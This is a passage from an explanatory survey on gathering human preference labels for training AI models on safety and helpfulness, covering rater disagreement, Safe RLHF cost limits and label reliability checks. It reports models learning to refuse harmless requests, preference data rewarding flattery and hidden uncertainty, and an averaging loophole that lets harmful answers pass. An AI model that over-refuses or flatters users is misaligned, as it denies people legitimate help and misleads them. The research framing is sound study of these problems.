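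Differences between groups' ratings affected the models trained on them. Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train seven models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings improved toxicity scores by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings led to scores 5.0 points higher than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings led to scores 4.7 points higher than training on Black participants'.

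However, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores reflect its own standard of toxicity and emotional awareness. A higher score may mean that a group's ratings produced a better model, or only that the group's standard was closer to GPT-4o-mini's. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it can't show which group's judgement is better.

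### What arena voters reward

The setting also matters. Findeis and colleagues compared votes on Chatbot Arena with labels in two other data sets, MultiPref and PRISM. MultiPref's annotators judged answers to prompts from several existing data sets, while PRISM is a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The next table converts their agreement figures into win rates, with the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the trait in brackets.

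| How often this answer won | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with less harmful information | 34% (6%) | 67% (6%) | 69% (12%) |
| The more offensive one | 87% (1%) | 15% (1%) | 29% (2%) |
| The one that refused more | 13% (7%) | 59% (5%) | 34% (16%) |

Arena voters chose the less harmful answer only about a third of the time. One likely reason is that they wrote the prompts themselves. Someone who asks for an offensive joke usually wants one, and the people it would hurt don't get a vote. Dislike of refusals probably explains part of the result too, since refusing is an easy way to be less harmful. But it can't explain all of it, because refusals also lost most of their comparisons in PRISM, where the less harmful answer usually won.

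An AI model decided which answer was less harmful, and the researchers did not compare its judgements of harm with human ones. The rows on harm and offence are also based on few pairs. For example, the more offensive answer could be identified in only 70 of the 10,000 arena conversations. The exact percentages are uncertain, but arena votes are clearly a poor source of safety labels. A developer who trains on them may teach a model to give users harmful content when they ask for it.

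### A written policy or a record of disagreement

When raters disagree about harm, a developer can write a policy that decides the answer or keep the full range of views.

The case for a policy is strongest when a mistake could be disastrous. Few people would want a majority vote of five crowd workers to decide whether a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, and the workers may not know which details are dangerous. A policy also lets outsiders see and challenge the rule, and AI judges can apply its written principles to far more answers than people can read.

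A policy lets whoever writes the rules decide what counts as harmful, even though people still disagree. PKU-SafeRLHF's guidelines class an organised, unauthorised, medium-sized protest as moderate harm, and inciting views in favour of overthrowing the government as moderate harm to national security. Many people would reject those rules, especially in countries with strong protections for protest. Annotators who follow them will have high agreement, and a developer elsewhere who downloads the labels may never notice that the rules are disputed.

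Aroyo and colleagues argue for recording how each group of raters voted, because people's experiences affect what they find harmful and a single "correct" label hides those differences. Ali and colleagues provide some practical support, finding that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. But keeping every rating also meant training on about three ratings per answer instead of one majority label, so part of the gain may come from having more training data.

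One objection is that the record preserves mistakes along with sincere opinions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two, and removing raters who seem careless can change the verdicts. Cost is another objection. Raters took a median of about two minutes per conversation, so collecting 104 ratings for one conversation takes about three and a half hours and costs $52 at $15 an hour.

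Developers who record disagreement must also decide how the model should act on it. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, the model must still either tell it or not. Developers need a rule for such cases, such as having the model avoid anything that at least 20% of any group finds offensive. This kind of rule is unreliable when the groups are small. If 20% of 22 raters object, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%.

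The two approaches suit different kinds of harm. A policy should decide whether an answer gives dangerous help or violates privacy, because those judgments depend on expert knowledge or law. The range of views matters more for offence, where people's reactions are the harm being measured. Even under a policy, keeping each rater's original label takes almost no extra work and shows where the rules conflict with what people think.

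Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that a single reward model will learn a rule that all raters follow if the rule is strict enough. In simulated control tasks, however, their reward model also over-rewarded the majority's other preferences.

### When models refuse too much

A model can win a safety comparison most easily by refusing to answer. "Sorry, I can't help with that" contains no dangerous instructions or insults, so a rater who judges only harm will rarely mark it down. A model trained on such ratings can learn to refuse harmless requests as well.

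Ganguli and colleagues tested a system in which a language model wrote 16 answers at each turn and a reward model chose the two least harmful to show the worker. Of the four types of model they tested, this was the one workers found hardest to get harmful answers from, but it tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

Red-team data makes the problem of over-refusal worse. Its prompts come from people trying to elicit harmful answers, so it contains few cases in which refusing is a mistake. Designers need to add harmless prompts that sound dangerous and ask raters which answer is more helpful. They can then track how often the trained model refuses those prompts.

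Refusing can also be unsafe. A parent who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a small child may have just found an open packet. The safest response is to tell them to call a poison centre at once and give them the information they need. Raters should count the harm a refusal could cause, and the instructions should include an example like this one.

How a model refuses also matters. PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness guidelines compare two refusals to a user who wants to hurt someone with sulphuric acid. The first only apologises, while the second explains the danger, describes first aid for acid burns and suggests professional help. The guidelines rank the second higher because it gives the user more useful information. A rater who judged only harm would have little reason to prefer the second, since both are safe.

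### Harm to raters

Workers who judge safety have to read material that most people would rather avoid. Ganguli and colleagues consulted trust and safety professionals before starting, warned workers about upsetting content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Bai and colleagues report that they often invited workers to stop and switch to the helpfulness task. In surveys and informal feedback, workers said they enjoyed the red-team task and reported no significant negative emotions.

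The feedback from Anthropic's workers is reassuring but limited evidence. The company that paid them also collected the feedback, and people who found the task distressing could have left early. The workers also chose their own topics. We can infer little from their experience about the effects of working on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators spent eight hours a day, five days a week, on a project with prompts that covered abuse, trafficking and violence.

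Designers can reduce the risk by letting raters opt out of particular categories, paying them for items they skip, limiting daily exposure and mixing in harmless material. Software can also filter out obvious cases so that raters read only those that need judgement.

Some of the methods that improve safety labels also increase raters' exposure to harmful content. Asking 104 people about every conversation shows disagreement much better than asking five, but all 104 then have to read the worst conversations. Large panels are easier to justify for mild or disputed content. For graphic material that a written policy clearly forbids, one or two trained raters are usually enough.

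## Combining the criteria into one preference

Suppose a user asks what internal temperature a roast chicken must reach to be safe to eat. The first answer is only "74°C. Use a thermometer." The second is friendly and well organised, with tips on resting and carving, but it gives 63°C, which is the official US figure for a beef steak. In the third, the AI declines to give food safety advice and suggests asking a professional. The first answer is accurate, the second is the most pleasant to read, and the third contains nothing that could make anyone ill.

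If raters report only which answer is best overall, each has to decide how much a wrong temperature should count against a pleasant tone. Two raters can therefore agree about the accuracy, fluency and safety of all three answers and still choose different ones, and their labels won't show how they weighed the criteria.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowd workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time when they compared answers on helpfulness alone and 66.5% of the time on harmlessness alone. When they gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7%, where chance would produce 50%. This is probably because workers weighted the two criteria differently. Researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

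### Estimating the weights raters used

Researchers can estimate hidden weights by checking which qualities go with winning, as Hosking and colleagues did with quality ratings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied the idea to about 5,200 Chatbot Arena votes, leaving out ties and longer conversations. GPT-4 Turbo scored both answers in each pair on properties such as friendliness and clarity and listed their errors by severity. The researchers then fitted this formula separately for each kind of prompt:

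P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)))

Each φ is 1 if A does better on a property, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are tied. Each α is the weight that voters give the property. The table shows the weights for errors as win rates for an answer that has fewer errors than the other but is otherwise equal.

| Fewer errors of this kind | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
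| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

A 62.9% win rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.53. A property that wins 55% of the time has a weight of 0.20, so three such advantages, perhaps in length, tone and layout, are enough to outweigh a severe error, though it would take six for GPT-4 Turbo.

People also liked answers that supported their opinions, and favoured this property most in the 388 prompts where users had expressed a view. They disliked answers that admitted a limitation, especially when the request was unsafe or the conversation was casual. Training a model on such votes would reward it for flattering users and hiding its uncertainty.

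The weights varied with the task. Avoiding severe errors mattered most to people on exam questions and requests for knowledge, but it wasn't among their top three properties when they asked for advice.

These estimates probably exaggerate the gap between people and GPT-4 Turbo, because GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the errors. Its preferences naturally fit its own labels better than people's preferences do. When four of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the errors it had found. Voters may also have missed some errors. They were asking their own questions, so paid raters may weigh the criteria differently.

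Li and colleagues tested their estimates by telling four models to write answers with the three properties people liked most, or the three they liked least. Two of the researchers then judged the answers to 80 prompts. The disliked properties lowered the models' win rates by 2.5 to 20 percentage points, but the liked ones raised them by at most 3.75. The estimates therefore seem better at identifying properties people dislike than those they like.

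### Two analyses of summaries

Summaries make accuracy easier to study because researchers can check them against the source. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published. GPT-4 split each summary into separate facts, checked them against the post, and answered yes-or-no questions about qualities such as fluency.

When a summary won, the researchers counted a win for each of its traits over each of the losing summary's traits, excluding traits that both shared. They then used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to give each trait a strength, p, where the chance that trait i beats trait j is p_i / (p_i + p_j).

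The strongest trait was having the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice (0.074). Next came being unambiguous (0.059), matching the post's style (0.050) and being fluent (0.043). Having no invented facts ranked only seventh (0.038), but having three or more ranked last (0.007). By the formula, "no invented facts" beats "three or more" 85% of the time, but "fluent" beats "no invented facts" 53% of the time.

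This method gives traits credit for wins they did not cause. If a summary wins because it is accurate, its fluency gets just as much credit. Hu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and they found that fluent summaries also tended to be free of invented facts. As a check, they added meaningless random traits, and none was among the most or least favoured. This check shows that the method can ignore random traits, but not that it can separate fluency from the good qualities that accompany it.

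Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, used a simpler measure as part of a framework called PROFILE. For each factor, they counted the pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, the pairs in which it had less, and the ties:

factor score = (more − less) / (more + less + ties)

A score of 1 means the preferred answer always had more of the factor, and −1 means it always had less. The table gives some of the scores for human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and between answers on a Reddit forum about academic life.

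| Factor | Summaries | Academic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | 0.596 | – |
| Answers the question | – | 0.248 |
| Number of facts | 0.328 | 0.162 |
| Length | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Coherence | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| Fluency | −0.072 | 0.088 |
| Share of facts that are unsupported | −0.037 | −0.074 |

Fluency was the fourth-strongest trait in DecipherPref, but in PROFILE the more fluent summary lost slightly more often than it won. Both studies used summaries from the same OpenAI release, but DecipherPref asked GPT-4 whether each summary was fluent, while PROFILE used an automatic score from 0 to 1. The estimated weight of fluency therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure fluency.

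The near-zero score for unsupported facts is also ambiguous. It would be the same whether summaries differed on this in every pair and the more faithful one won 52% of the time, or they differed in only a tenth of pairs and the more faithful one won 68% of those. In the first case raters hardly care about invented facts, while in the second they care quite a lot but rarely see pairs that differ in this way.

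A designer can measure the weights more directly by running a pilot that includes pairs in which the criteria conflict, such as the blunt and polished chicken answers. If many raters choose the polished answer, the instructions need a rule for such conflicts.

### Three rules, three winners

The main rules are a priority order, a weighted sum and a limit on harm. The next table applies them to the chicken answers, using invented scores for helpfulness (r) and harm (c). An answer with a harm score above zero is unsafe. The refusal has the lowest harm score because it contains nothing harmful.

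| Answer | r | c | Priority order, safety first | Weighted sum | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 1 | −1 | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Polished and wrong | 3 | 0.5 | 3rd | 1st | Excluded |
| Refusal | −2 | −2 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

Accuracy has no score of its own here. Giving the wrong cooking temperature for chicken counts as harm because undercooked meat can make people ill. A harmless mistake, such as the wrong release date for a film, would affect the result only if it lowered the helpfulness score.

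### A priority order

With safety first, the rule is:

A beats B if c_A < c_B, or if c_A = c_B and r_A > r_B

When safety ranks first, the refusal beats the blunt answer, even if the blunt answer is ten times as helpful. A strict order of criteria works best when workers often rate the two answers equal on the first criterion, as they do for safety on everyday prompts, because the next criterion then decides. If ties on the first criterion are very rare, the later criteria have little effect on the preference.

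For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues ranked the criteria differently in training and evaluation. Contractors labelling the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers describe as what they really cared about. The researchers did not use this second order in training because the model would then have had to learn when to refuse. Risks vary between applications, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests.

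The reward model therefore learned from labels that prioritized the criteria in a different order from the one used to evaluate the final model. A contractor following the training order could notice the error in the polished chicken answer and still be correct to choose it. InstructGPT did well in the evaluations anyway, but anyone who reuses such labels as evidence of truthfulness could be badly misled.

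The evaluation instructions also didn't put the criteria in a strict order. They read, "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." But contractors were to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and didn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Truthfulness and harmlessness had no fixed order. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, contractors were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or call a tie if they couldn't tell.

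This exception is sensible, but it leaves raters to decide what "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes" mean. It can also produce circular preferences. Suppose the chicken question isn't high-stakes, "much more helpful" means a gap of at least 2, and "slightly less harmless" means a gap of at most 1.5. The polished answer then beats the blunt one, and the blunt one beats the refusal. But the refusal beats the polished answer, because the gap in harmlessness is too large for the exception to apply. A rater following the instructions would give these three labels, but no reward model could fit all three.

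### A weighted sum

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another:

score = r − ν × c

The weight ν is the amount of helpfulness worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. When ν is 1, the polished answer wins with a score of 2.5, against 2 for the blunt answer and 0 for the refusal. The blunt answer wins when ν is between 1.33 and 3, and the refusal wins when ν is above 3. A developer can therefore make any of the three answers win by changing ν, and someone who sees only the final scores would not know that the result depended on this choice.

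The weight's effect also depends on the scales of the scores. If a new harm model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same ν penalises harm twice as much. Developers who retrain either scoring model need to check how the sum ranks some known conflicts before reusing the old weight.

A more basic problem is that enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. An answer with a harm score of 5 would beat the blunt chicken answer if its helpfulness score were above 7. This trade-off may be acceptable for clumsy wording, but not for instructions that could kill someone.

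A sum also assumes that each additional unit of a quality matters equally. The DecipherPref results suggest otherwise. Having three or more invented facts was the least favoured trait, while having one was among neither the most nor the least favoured. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a linear formula can distort the preferences researchers infer, the resulting rankings and the apparent importance of each criterion. The paper's alternative assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall judgement.

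### A limit on harm

The third rule is to choose the most helpful answer that is safe enough:

maximise r, subject to c ≤ 0

This excludes the polished chicken answer, and the blunt one beats the refusal on helpfulness. Helpfulness can't make up for exceeding the limit, as it can with the weighted sum, and an answer gains no advantage from being safer than it needs to be, as it does with the priority order.

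Dai and colleagues built Safe RLHF around this idea, training a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons alone can't provide the zero point that a limit needs, so the researchers also trained the cost model on workers' labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary. The model's probability that an answer with cost c is unsafe is 1 / (1 + exp(−c)), which gives 62% for the polished chicken answer, 27% for the blunt one and 12% for the refusal.

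The helpfulness labels do not reflect harm at all. In one example, the user asks how to become a serial killer, and a more complete, better organised set of instructions is labelled more helpful than a refusal that explains the legal risks. Only the cost model keeps a system trained on such labels from learning to give the instructions.

It is hard to guarantee that every possible answer stays under the limit, so the researchers limited the average instead:

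maximise average r, subject to average c + d ≤ 0

The constant d adjusts how strict the limit is. Safe RLHF trains the language model to increase a weighted sum, r − λ × c. During training, the weight λ rises when average harm is over the limit and falls when it is under.

The researchers compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. Once λ settles, however, training with a fixed weight of the same size would have the same objective, so the advantage probably comes from finding a suitable weight automatically and adjusting it as the model improves.

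After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original on helpfulness, which implies they would prefer its answers 89% of the time. So the model was not avoiding harm simply by refusing everything.

Limiting only the average harm creates a loophole, because safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose d is 0 and a model gives the polished answer, which tells users to undercook their chicken, two-thirds of the time and the blunt one the rest. Its average harm is 0, so it meets the limit, and its average helpfulness is 2.33, compared with 1 for a model that always gives the blunt answer.

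*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". It replaces c with max(c, 0), so that very safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones, and requires the average to be zero. In the paper's experiments, this produced safer models than Safe RLHF did.

Every version of the limit depends on the accuracy of the cost model that enforces it. In Dai and colleagues' second and third rounds, the cost model correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. If it failed to flag 63°C as dangerous, the polished answer would pass the limit and win on helpfulness. A developer who cares about accuracy should therefore score it separately and set a limit for it, instead of relying on the cost model to detect false statements.

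The right limit also depends on where people will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues wanted developers to be able to adjust refusals for each application. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to do something similar without changing the trained model, by balancing reward against cost as the model writes each answer. A cooking site and a hospital could then use the same model with different limits, though someone would still have to choose each limit.

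## Checking whether the labels are reliable

Every rule for combining criteria assumes the labels are reliable. Before using the labels, a developer should check, in this order, whether workers read the answers, whether different workers agree, and whether the same worker would make the same choice again. Two workers who paste every pair into the same chatbot will agree with each other and reliably repeat their own choices, so high agreement and consistency mean little until someone has checked that workers read the answers. After these checks, the developer can examine what the remaining disagreement means.

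### Whether workers read the answers

Check items planted among the real pairs catch workers who ignore the text, but they show little about how everyone else reads. De Langis, Walker and colleagues studied this in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). They recruited 300 crowd workers and assigned three to compare each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The interface blurred all the text, and workers revealed words by moving the mouse over them. The data set, PreferRead, records which words each worker looked at, for how long and in what order.

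In 54% of trials, workers reread something. In 38% they returned to the answer they eventually chose, and in 25% to the one they rejected. Of the workers who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. The researchers think these workers were confirming a decision. People might also favour whichever answer they have just read, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Many workers decided before reaching the end of the answers. They skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one, mostly in the later parts. Stopping early is reasonable when an answer starts badly enough, but it can cause a worker to miss a dangerous instruction in the last paragraph. Some check items should therefore have their only flaw near the end.

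Workers who agreed with each other reread more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the answers more often, which happened in 18% of trials, and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word instead of 315). Answers of similar quality probably cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so a developer shouldn't treat a slow, hesitant worker as a poor one. The share of words that workers uncovered had no clear link with agreement. This is only mildly reassuring, because workers who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss the same error.

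Blurring the text slows workers down, so few projects will want to do it. Recording the time spent on each pair is easier. The prompt and answers in PreferRead averaged 356 words in total, which would take about 90 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A quick choice is fine when one answer is obviously bad, but a worker who usually takes 15 seconds can't be reading most of the text.

### Workers who use AI

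A worker who hands the task to a chatbot can pass all of these checks, because the chatbot will get most check items right and the worker can wait a minute before submitting.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI when asked to summarise text. The rate for comparing answers could be well below 40%, because AI saves less effort when workers only have to click on an answer, or well above it, because chatbots have become much better and more widely used since 2023.

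Software that detects AI-written text can't identify workers who use AI if they only choose between A and B. Comparing workers' labels with their colleagues' can even favor workers who cheat this way. In one of the data sets that Zhang, Pang and colleagues studied, GPT-4's labels gave more information about an expert's choices than another expert's labels did, so a worker who copied GPT-4 could look better than an honest one.

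A developer can check labels without knowing the right answers by measuring what a worker's labels have in common with other people's beyond what an AI could have supplied. The developer first has a popular chatbot label the same pairs of answers, then groups the pairs by the chatbot's choice. Within each group, the developer compares how often a worker and a colleague agree on the same pair with how often the worker's label for one pair matches the colleague's label for a different pair.

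An invented example shows why this works. Take only the pairs where the chatbot picks A, and suppose careful workers also pick A in 70% of them. Suppose too that two careful workers match 75% of the time on the same pair, because they notice the same details. On two different pairs they match only by chance, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Their score is the difference, 17 points. A worker who copies the chatbot always picks A, so they match a careful worker 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, and their score is zero. A worker who clicks at random also scores zero.

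The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons by replacing some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. With the method, a real worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time, on average across the simulated crowds. The figure was 65% when workers were scored by counting how often they matched their colleagues, and 70% with the best alternatives.

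The method works best when the developer uses the same AI model as the cheats, so it is worth trying several. It can miss workers who read the answers and then mix their own view with the chatbot's. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are now old, and a newer model that predicts people's choices better would make cheating harder to detect. Some real workers also scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies checking someone's work, but not refusing to pay them.

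### Measuring agreement

Once careless workers are out, a developer can give some pairs to two or more people and count how often they choose the same label. This share is the raw agreement. It can be high by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others, so researchers usually correct it:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The common statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa assumes that each rater picks labels at random at their own usual rates. For each label, it multiplies the two raters' rates together, then adds up the results. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative, uses

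chance agreement = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ π(1 − π)

where K is the number of possible labels and π is the average rate at which the two raters use each one. This estimate is small when one label dominates. Gwet's reasoning is that people guess only on the hard cases, and that raters who nearly always choose the same label probably aren't guessing much.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs on safety. Each chooses "both good" 90 times, answer A five times and answer B five times, and they give the same label to 85 pairs.

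| Statistic | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | – | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815 | 0.19 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.0925 | 0.83 |

These labels look nearly worthless if judged only by kappa, but excellent if judged only by AC1. With these totals, the raters can have picked the same winner in at most two pairs. If they did so in two, both chose "both good" in 83 pairs, and at least one of them picked a winner in the other 17. The labels are good evidence that most of the answers are harmless, but very poor evidence about which answer in a pair is safer. A reward model learns from the winners, so the low kappa is the better guide for training.

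Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0 despite 99.5% raw agreement. AC1 would be 0.995. This kappa reflects too few rejections to tell whether the annotators would reject the same items. Developers should publish the full table of who chose what, or at least both statistics and the agreement on pairs where at least one annotator picked a winner.

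Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also do this when some labels are missing. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, such as when one rater chooses "A slightly better" and another chooses "A much better".

The next table gives figures for several preference data sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated those for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. The figures for research reports come from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports. The last row comes from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which compares human and AI judges.

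| Data set | Who compared | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowd workers and researchers | 63% | about 0.26 |
| PreferRead | Three crowd workers per pair | – | 0.25 (alpha) |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Crowd workers | 69.0% | about 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, harmlessness | Crowd workers | 66.5% | about 0.33 |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors | 72.6% | – |
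| MultiPref | Two crowd workers and two experts per pair | – | 0.27 (weighted kappa) |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per pair | – | 0.39 (weighted kappa) |
| Research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4% | 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| AI judge comparison | Five annotators per pair | – | 0.47 (alpha) |

The figures marked "about" assume that raters had to choose A or B and chose each equally often, which makes chance agreement 50% and kappa equal to twice the raw agreement minus one. The HelpSteer2 figure comes from differences between separate ratings, not from direct comparisons. The rows use different statistics and prompts, so small gaps between them aren't meaningful. But no figure is close to 1, even for experts, and raw agreement of around 70% is normal for this kind of work.

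*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model could predict their labels, but the limit is higher. For example, if 80% of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks A matches 80% of the labels.

In some projects, much of the disagreement is about when to call a tie. In the AI judge comparison, 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a winner. When both annotators picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68. In such projects, clearer rules on how big a difference must be to justify picking a winner would probably help more than better annotators.

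Measuring agreement takes a reasonably large sample. If two people label 200 pairs and agree on 70%, the true rate could be from about 64% to 76%. Agreement also can't reveal a bias that most workers share, and a majority vote would amplify that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could create a shared bias, for example if tired or distressed raters reward emotional reassurance. The paper has no data yet, but a developer could look for the bias by comparing labels from the start and end of long shifts.

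### Whether workers would choose the same answer again

Workers may disagree with each other because they want different things, but a worker who gives two different verdicts on the same answers may never have had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine labels.

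Survey research gives reasons to check whether labels are reliable. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later psychologists found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. People can also take a word like "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative, comforting or practical.

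Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two data sets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the person probably had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, and seemed to have formed one on the spot in another 14. In one of those 14, the answer was a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as either balanced or evasive.

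These cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. The explanations are also uncertain. PRISM's participants often saw several models' answers side by side, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the answers shown next to it.

The second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but on average raters gave the first 80 and the second 65. The first mentions ignoring alarms, so many raters may have seen a real difference.

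In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. The paper's headline figure for removing the most inconsistent raters is 18.6%, but this seems to include another 11 prompts whose verdicts flipped when only the less consistent half voted. Together, the two counts make 28 prompts, which is almost exactly 18.6% of the total.

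The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 100 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones. This may explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters could remove people who make finer distinctions.

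All of this evidence comes from ratings, but comparisons remove one source of inconsistency. Someone who rates two answers 60 and 40 on Monday, then 80 and 60 on Thursday, has raised both ratings by 20 points but would choose the same answer both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

People often change their choice when they compare the same two answers again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

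People can have a preference and still repeat their choice only 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate from someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry formula can handle this kind of inconsistency. But two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree only 68% of the time, so raw agreement of around 70% may reflect less disagreement about values than it seems to.

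Workers may hold some preferences even less firmly than the repeat rates suggest. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 crowd workers chose between AI answers, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each worker's choices before asking for reasons. Of these workers, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Their reasons for choices they hadn't made were as long as their other reasons and took as long to write. But some of the reasons fitted the answer the worker had originally picked, so part of the first judgement had survived. A written reason is useful for checking facts but is weak evidence that the worker felt strongly.

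Repeating some pairs is a cheap way to measure whether workers' choices are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend placing at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably showing it in a later session. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% costs $250. If workers must match their earlier choice on at least 14 of 20 repeats, someone who chooses at random has a 6% chance of passing, and someone who repeats their choice 80% of the time has a 91% chance. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to catch random clicking but not to rank careful workers. Showing half of the repeats with the answers in the opposite order also exposes workers who favour one side of the screen.

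### What the remaining disagreement means

Many researchers see disagreement between raters as useful information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone chose a tie or a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each data set and noted every likely cause of the disagreement.

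| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt that could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

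In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the database's strengths in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Raters could reasonably prefer either, because the prompt doesn't make clear which the user wanted.

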